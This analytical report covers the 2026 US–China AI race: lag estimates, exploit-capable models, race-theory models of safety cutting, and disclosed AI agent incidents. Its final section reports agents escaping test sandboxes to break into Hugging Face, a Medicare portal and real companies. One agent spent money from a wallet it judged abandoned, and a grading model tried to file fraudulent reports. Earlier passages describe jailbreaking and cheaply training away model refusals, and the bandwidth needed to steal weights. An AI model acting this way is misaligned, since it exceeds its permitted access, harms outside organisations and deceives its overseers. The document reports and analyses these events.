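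Some attackers did make the effort. The security firm Dream told Greig that suspected Chinese hackers had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, and that two of them appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The US cybersecurity agency declined to comment. If Dream is right, most of the break-ins came two or three days after the patches were released and before the 29 October deadline for federal agencies to install them. Dream also found evidence that the hackers had installed Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Hackers still had access to other AI models while Mythos Preview was withheld from the public, and adapting an attack to each target will take less work as models get better at developing exploits.

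Defenders had about two months' warning of the PHP flaws, and auditors had reported one of them two years earlier. More time would have helped only if PHP's developers had used it to agree on a fix. Premise 2 is weaker for this kind of defence because many of the people who must act on the lead are volunteers and website owners with no connection to the leading AI company.

### If a Chinese developer had been first

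Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This is plausible, especially since the model's clearest advance was in developing exploits. Attackers would have had the 12 weeks that defenders got instead, and nobody outside China would have known to hurry.

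How much worse this would have been depends on what Beijing did with the flaws. It could have kept them secret for its hackers, sent fixes to the developers, or done some of each. Chinese banks and power companies also use Linux and PHP, so secrecy would have left China exposed to anyone else who found the same flaws. Beijing might still have accepted that risk if it expected to be months ahead. Anthropic's scenario is therefore a good reason for the United States to avoid being second, even if it overstates how freely China could have used the advantage.

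China has the same worry about the United States. Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. One Chinese security analyst wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening its swords. A programme that lets American companies repair their software first can look to Beijing like preparation for an attack.

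### Whether Anthropic created the danger

Critics can object that Project Glasswing protected the world from a danger Anthropic had created. The flaws were years old, but Mythos Preview made them much cheaper to exploit. Anthropic admitted in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. If the earlier trend had continued, no model would have developed exploits this well until about November, so Anthropic brought that ability forward by about seven months. Nine weeks after the announcement, it put a related model, Claude Fable, on general sale with safeguards. US export controls took the model off sale three days later.

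Defenders could also have used those seven months without Mythos Preview, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, dates one notable jump in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, in February. A company that spent $100 million on repairs using models like Opus 4.6 might have achieved much of what Project Glasswing did, without giving anyone a better way to attack.

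But probably nobody would have spent the money. Mythos Preview frightened companies and governments into acting, and it helped lead the White House to issue an order on frontier models in June. Anthropic could also have delayed the danger only briefly by holding back, because OpenAI was a few months behind and was improving its models' programming skills for the same commercial reasons. Since the capability was coming anyway, it was better for a company that gave defenders early access to have it first. But OpenAI and Moonshot can also reason that the capability is coming anyway, and it comes sooner when every developer reasons this way.

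## Kimi and how long a lead over China lasts

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October. It published the weights of each within about two weeks, so outsiders can test both models. The two releases help test premise 2, that a state can keep a lead and use it. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about two to 12 months, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure it.

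### Turning a score into a lag

The usual way to measure the lead is to take a Chinese model's score on a test, find when an American model first reached that score, and count the days between. Raschka did this with an index from the tester Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 1 September |
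|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Moonshot opens K3.1 Pro to its customers | 53 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights | 64 |
| 3 December | Raschka compares the leading models | 93 |

An open-weight model took 64 days to catch up with Fable 5.1. The 93-day figure is how far behind the best open-weight model was on a particular day, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model.

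Measuring the lag only on release days makes followers look closer than they usually are. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model overtook it, that lag would have grown to about 190 days by 3 November and dropped to 64 the next day. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle". Averaging over many months avoids this problem. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

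China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models' scores were only about 3 percent behind those of US models, the smallest difference on record. A gap of that size could take a month or a year to close, depending on how fast scores are rising and how hard the remaining questions are.

### Why the estimates disagree

The US government's testers at CAISI get a longer lag than most. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April, about eight months behind. Its method comes from school testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

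p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI reports the results on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. To measure the lag in months, CAISI looked for an American model about as capable as V4 Pro and found GPT-5, which was eight months old.

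In DeepSeek's own tests, the same model matched American models only two months old. But DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" in its technical paper, as quoted by CFR, an American think tank.

The choice of tests explains most of the difference. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of one set of competition maths problems, which were too easy to separate them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes unintentionally, because its questions end up in their training data. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, also found that across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

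CAISI is part of a government that wants America to be ahead. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it doesn't always find such a long lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this June model from another Beijing company was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

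Hacking tests give results in between. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's UK AISI, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's hacking index and a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
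| DeepSeek's test results, as read by CAISI | V4 Pro, April | 2 months |
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro on a broad index, December | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models on a broad index, 2026 average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability, June | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
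| CAISI | V4 Pro, general ability, April | 8 months |

Three months is a fair figure for broad public tests. Four to eight months is probably more accurate for hacking and unfamiliar work, which matter more for national security than exam questions. Both figures are well short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's hopeful scenario. They could also overstate the lead over China, since most of these comparisons leave out Chinese models with private weights. A CAISI assessment of K3.1 Pro might have settled some of this, but in early December NIST's list of CAISI publications included none.

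It is even harder to tell whether the lead is growing. One tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts DeepSeek V3 almost ten months behind in December 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, released a few weeks later, 130 days behind, so one release cut the lag by more than half. In June 2026, in *Prediction*, the AI engineer Dborin (2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. He didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December Raschka found a gap of 93 days.

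Journalists also disagreed about whether the gap was narrowing or widening. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing it. Two months later, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to as much as nine months.

### Level on science, behind on hacking

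Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on science questions but far behind it in hacking. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Moonshot AI reported a score of 93.5 for K3, against 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 never turned one into an exploit that could run an attacker's own code, while the best models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged between 28 and 29 steps.

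The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain the pattern. American models answer science and programming questions freely, so a rival can collect the answers and train on them, but the models block many hacking requests, which leaves little to copy. If this is right, a company can keep rivals from copying a dangerous skill for a while by not selling it.

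But the next Chinese release suggests that the protection is weak. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company built it on the same base model as June's GLM-5.2 and credited all the gains to further training. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that models with similar hacking ability "have now arrived". According to their figures, given in Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 zero.

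So a Chinese company made most of this jump in about two months. Z.ai is unlikely to have copied the skill from Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had never put that model on general sale. The GLM-5.3 weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sooner than one would have expected from K3's hacking results in July. Barry estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3, so it may have been weaker at other kinds of hacking.

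### How a lead leaks

Chinese labs do a good deal of their own research, as GLM-5.3 suggests. They can also catch up by using work that American companies have already paid for, and each way of doing so needs a different countermeasure.

Publication is the easiest way for rivals to learn a method, because a paper makes it available to everyone at once. American frontier developers now publish much less about how they build their models, while Moonshot's description of K3 gives details down to the model's 896 "experts", or specialised parts, of which 16 handle any given piece of text. Secrecy can hide how a method works, but when a company launches a model with a new ability, its rivals still learn that the ability is possible and roughly where to look. Secrecy also stops American companies from learning from one another.

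To distil a model, a lab needs the model's answers to large numbers of questions. The seller can check who its customers are, ban accounts that behave suspiciously, and hide the model's full reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. These steps make copying slower and more expensive but can't stop it, because a lab can spread its questions over many accounts or go through a reseller, and each question may look like any other customer's. Withholding the model works better but gives up the revenue that pays for the next one. Distillation also involves a delay, because a lab can't start copying a model until it has access to it, so distillation alone helps a follower stay close behind but is a poor way to overtake the leader.

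Smuggled chips and rented computing time provide compute, not knowledge. Compute matters for Kimi in particular because, as Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot kept K3's base and spent much more compute on reinforcement learning. Stricter customs enforcement and a law against renting banned chips abroad would make the next upgrade of this kind slower and more expensive. Neither would affect chips already in China, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips a lab needs.

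Employees take what they know with them when they change jobs. Trade-secret law can punish someone who copies files, but it can't erase experience, and California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Washington could bar Chinese citizens from sensitive jobs at American labs. That would block one way that knowledge reaches China, but some of the researchers turned away would go to work for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

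The theft of weights would do the most damage in a single day, because the thief gets a finished model without doing any of the research or training. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at roughly half a byte each, so the whole model takes up about 1.5 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same copy would take more than four months. The servers could still answer many customers under that limit, because text takes up so little space. The limit does not stop an employee who can reach the machines in person, so developers also need to control who can enter the building and who can read the files. A thief who succeeds still gets only the current model, not the skills to build its successor.

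Nobody knows how many months all these measures together would add. Ahmed's nine months is one guess, only slightly longer than the lag CAISI had already found in April. An article in Just Security calls for the United States to go further and take "direct action to degrade China’s AI developers". That might lengthen the lead, but it would also give Beijing more reason to treat American AI as a threat.

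### When everyone catches up at once

When Moonshot or Z.ai publishes weights, criminal gangs and small states get the model the same day as the Chinese army. The lag on hacking is therefore also an estimate of how soon almost anyone will have abilities that only a few American companies control today. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model, but UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights.

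Chinese developers have improved some safeguards since 2025, when DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests in a CAISI test that used a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. By July 2026 GLM-5.2 refused most such requests even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to build an exploit without any openly malicious purpose, and K3's safeguards didn't stop such work either. In Anthropic's study, Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but the government results for GLM-5.2 and K3 also show large gaps in Chinese models' safeguards.

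All of these tests used only prompts, so they understate the risk. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away, which costs about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, according to Vonk. This is cheap because refusal training mostly changes which questions a model answers and doesn't remove the information it has learned.

Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking knowledge by removing cyberattack material from its training, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal, but a determined attacker could train the model further on public hacking material. Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, according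 to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw.

Cost is not much of a barrier. A model of K3's size needs about 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold its weights. Most criminals don't own that many, but they can rent them. Smaller models are cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

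Defenders also benefit from open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. A critic quoted there responds that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment that supports the critic, in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits. A leader that uses its head start to fix the world's software may therefore also reveal the vulnerabilities to attackers.

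The US government can't recall a foreign model, but it can test one quickly and warn people. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). CAISI and its British counterpart took a week to assess K3. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, and by then anyone who wanted its weights had them.

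### A race without a finish line

The pattern so far is that American companies release a better model, Chinese companies match it some months later, and by then the Americans have released another. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as stuck in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason. Officials usually call the rivalry a race, which suggests that it will end when someone wins, but this pattern shows no point at which the United States could stop and still be ahead.

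Critics of the race metaphor add that when the leader speeds up, its followers do too. Suppose China always stays five months behind, and the United States is 20 months away from some dangerous capability. If American companies double their speed, they get there in ten months, and China gets there in 15 instead of 25. The lead is still five months, but everyone has ten months less to prepare. On this view, a leader that slows down also slows its rivals, so it gives up less of its lead by being cautious than it seems to.

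This argument depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American ones. The example is about right if they mostly copy, but if they mostly do their own research, an American slowdown just shortens the lead. K3 is strong in exactly the subjects that American models answer freely, which is some evidence of copying. GLM-5.3's rapid progress in hacking is evidence of independent ability. Chinese labs probably do some of both, so slowing down would shorten the American lead somewhat but also delay China somewhat.

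Supporters of a lead can accept all this and still want one. A state that stays five months ahead has about five months' notice of what its rivals will soon be able to do, and can use the time to repair software, warn hospitals and power companies, and prepare its armed forces. It also has substantially better models at any given moment. Epoch AI compares the average gap on its index to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and a government in a crisis would much rather have GPT-5.5. This is a good case for the weaker claim that security benefits from a lead. The claim holds even if no one ever wins the race for good, but the leader has to keep paying for better models indefinitely.

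The AI race would have something like a finish line if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the leader pulled away for good. In the spring, CFR suggested a milder version of this, in which the gap might be widening because American companies use AI to build their next models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against a widening gap, at least on broad tests, because it was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been three months earlier.

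## A model of a race between two developers

Critics of the AI race say that a developer with a rival close behind will skip precautions to stay ahead. If skipping them adds enough danger, premise 5 fails. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) turns this argument into a short mathematical model, which supporters of a lead can use as easily as critics can.

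### How the race works

In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

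A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). Capability and safety are on the same scale, so Δ is the lead as a fraction of the delay that complete precautions would cause. If that delay is 24 months, a lead of about five months is Δ = 0.2 and a lead of 12 months is Δ = 0.5. The 24 months are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

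Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Or it can undercut the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it the higher score and is worth almost s − Δ. It undercuts if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. The risk of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it again as a special case of a broader model.

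With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of s = 0.6 would lose. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and winning that way is worth more to it than the 0.3 it gets by letting the leader win. At s = 0.4 the follower no longer gains by undercutting the leader, so the leader chooses that level and the risk of disaster is 60%. The leader always wins in this version of the model, but the follower still makes the race dangerous by being close behind.

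| Lead | Disaster risk at e = 1 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Δ = 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Δ = 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

### A longer lead or less enmity

Supporters of a lead can point to the bottom row of the table. At e = 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero. Anthropic makes this argument when it says that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give American companies time to be careful. Critics can point out that lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk in every row, without anyone getting further ahead.

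The risk depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so a policy that increases both may leave the risk unchanged. For example, if tighter chip controls increased both the American lead and enmity by half, the risk would not change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. However, sharing technology can also shorten the lead, which would offset the benefit of reduced enmity.

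It's hard to say what value of e fits the United States and China. If the disaster is human extinction, few people would consider a safe Chinese victory equally bad, so e should be well below 1. If it is a serious but limited accident, some officials might prefer it to Chinese dominance. That would put e above 1, which the model doesn't allow. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that enmity is higher when the technology is more powerful, because losing is then worse.

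Premise 5 compares racing with the alternatives, and the model's payoffs allow a rough comparison. These are for Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5:

| What happens | Value to the leader | Value to the follower | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| The leader quits and the follower takes complete precautions | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Both take complete precautions | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

In this example the leader would be better off quitting than racing. Racing is better when enmity is high, because at e = 1 quitting is worth nothing to the leader and racing is worth 0.2. A longer lead can also make racing better. Racing beats quitting whenever Δ is greater than e(1 − e), which is never more than 0.25, so a leader with a lead above 0.25 should always prefer racing.

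Both teams do better under an agreement to take complete precautions than they do by racing, but each has to trust the other to keep it. If the leader keeps the agreement, the follower can win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.8. Cheating this way is worth almost 0.8 to the follower, while keeping the agreement is worth 0.5. The critics' case therefore depends on whether the United States and China could detect cheating. If they couldn't, premise 5 can hold even though both countries would prefer not to race.

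### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens with more teams, and with teams that know less about one another. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. With e = 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
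|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about where the teams stand. This is because a team that knows it is almost level with its rival can win by cutting precautions slightly, while a team that doesn't know where it stands expects the same cut to improve its chances only a little.

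There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. With a maximum capability of 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Ding's objection to Anthropic, that extra competitors sometimes reduce the danger, holds in this model only under such conditions. Those conditions don't fit AI in 2026 very well, because independent testers rank every major release within days, although developers still keep their unreleased models secret.

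The result about information also depends on the best team always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model, a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how reliably the better team wins. At m = 5 a team ahead by 0.2 wins 73% of the time, and at m = 20 it wins 98% of the time. Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners buys less. It can also make openness safer than secrecy, since a team that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble. In one of their examples, openness was the safer option below about m = 6 and the riskier one above it.

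In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge one another's progress, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. She is worried about war, and Armstrong and colleagues about accidents, so both could be right. Publishing test results might make a war by miscalculation less likely but a rushed release more likely.

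### Races with many rounds

The original model has a single round, in which each team chooses a safety level. Real developers can wait, learn more and decide again. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the research centre GovAI, models two states that do this. In each round, a state can wait, use a weaker but well-understood version of a technology, or use the most powerful version it can build.

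In the model, making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. Suppose the most powerful version of a weapon would cause a shared disaster 30% of the time and a weaker version 5% of the time, and both states use the weaker one because 30% is too risky. Engineers then reduce the 30% to 15%. If both states now decide that the powerful version is worth the risk and switch to it, the chance of disaster from each use rises from 5% to 15%. Economists call this *risk compensation*. If the states already use the most powerful version, this can't happen, and safety research makes the race safer.

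This also matters for premise 4. A company with a better way to control AI agents might release a model it would otherwise have held back, and the public could end up no safer. That is a reason to combine safety research with limits on what companies may release. It is only a weak reason to do less safety research, because companies already sell their most capable models within months of building them.

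Stafford and colleagues also found that a lead can be more dangerous than a tie, which never happens in the original model. A hostile follower that is behind but could still win by taking a risk may use a technology before it is ready. If it caught up, it could be more careful. A follower that is very far behind, or not especially hostile, tends to hold back. China's best models are three to eight months behind, which could be close enough for China to take that risk if relations are bad enough. In this model, export controls that slow China slightly could be worse than either no controls or much more effective ones.

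Repeated rounds also make agreements easier to keep, because a state that cheats can lose future benefits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that needs no outside enforcer, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow.

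### Who can cause the disaster, and what safety costs

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. AI has not worked that way so far. Claude and Kimi are both available, and an attacker can use whichever has weaker safeguards. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the loser's precautions matter too, the race became more dangerous, because each state benefits less from its own caution. An American company that uses its whole lead for testing does not protect anyone from a carelessly developed Chinese model released five months later, unless the United States also uses the lead to prepare for that model.

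If the race has no single winner, officials in Washington also have less reason to take risks. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the common belief there that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage. If he is right, coming second is less harmful than officials think. Persuading them of this would lower e without any concession from China.

The model also assumes that safety always slows development. Some precautions do, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in November, but others help a company compete. Better security keeps rivals from stealing its weights, and business customers will pay for an AI system that does what they ask. If much of the useful safety work also helps companies compete, the model exaggerates the danger of racing. Because the trade-off is an assumption, the model can't be evidence that developers really cut corners, and critics need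 observations to show that they do. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that AI companies already cut corners on safety and security because of competition.

Teams in the model also know exactly how safe they are. A real developer might think its safety level is 0.9 when it is 0.6, and the AI agent incidents of 2026 suggest that developers overestimate their control.

### Whether China is racing

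A state can also race against a rival that isn't racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that by 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviets had four, when the United States had 40.

The original model shows roughly how much this kind of mistake matters. A leader with Δ = 0.2 and e = 1 can expect 0.2 if it races, whatever its rival does. If it takes complete precautions, it gets 1 when the rival isn't racing and 0 when the rival is. Complete precautions are therefore the better choice unless the rival is more than 80% likely to be racing.

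Most of the evidence on the Chinese government's plans concerns adoption. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) contrasts an American focus on reaching superintelligence first with a Chinese focus on state control and widespread use. He reports that Beijing wants AI in 90% of the economy by 2030. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites the state planning agency's figure that AI has reached more than 80% of key industries. Xinhua is state media and doesn't explain what counts as reaching an industry, so the figure is better evidence of officials' goals than of actual use. *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reports that the industry ministry also plans to bring AI programming tools to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028.

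In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national target. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published a month later by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, disagreed. It describes frontier research and adoption as inseparable parts of one plan. It notes that Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020, that Shanghai launched its own programme in April 2025, and that President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that month to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

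Jamestown makes a good case that Beijing wants frontier models as well as adoption. It is less convincing on AGI, because the Chinese term it translates as "AGI" can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. Some of its examples, such as an Inner Mongolian contest for new applications, look more like adoption than a race to AGI.

Beijing's priorities could also change. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's focus on efficient models and practical uses partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. A government that puts adoption first because it lacks the resources to compete at the frontier might start racing once it has enough chips. VandeHei thinks both governments believe that the country with the most powerful AI will dominate the coming decades economically and militarily.

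Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to Jamestown. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Z.ai wants its next model to train itself entirely. His impression is that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

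Chinese officials and state media have also begun to discuss the dangers more openly. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with a government scientist under the headline "Better slow than sorry". In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, although jacquesthibs notes it didn't call for slowing down. Days later Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

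On this evidence, the Chinese government is probably not trying to reach superintelligence first whatever the risk or expense, and the chance that it is seems well below 80%. But the model is about developers, and Moonshot and Z.ai are clearly trying to catch up with the American frontier, so they could end up in a race without the government ordering it.

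## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The incidents test premise 4, because the developers failed to control models they were building. They also test premise 5, if competition made the developers careless. Armstrong and colleagues had to assume that developers cut corners when a rival is close, and these incidents offer some evidence on whether real developers do.

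### What the companies disclosed

The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging system. They also took over a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

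Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI, a leading American developer, did not know that its own models were responsible until 20 July.

An earlier break-in took much longer to come out. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. It wrote to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff saw the message the next day. The Australian government was responsible for some of the delay, since the prime minister's office learned of the breach about a week after the agency's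 staff saw the email.

The harm was small. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the agent had seen aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He still called the delay utterly unacceptable. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

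By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents acting without authorisation, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports about what it had found. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*.

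After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. In each case, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a setup error gave it access. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

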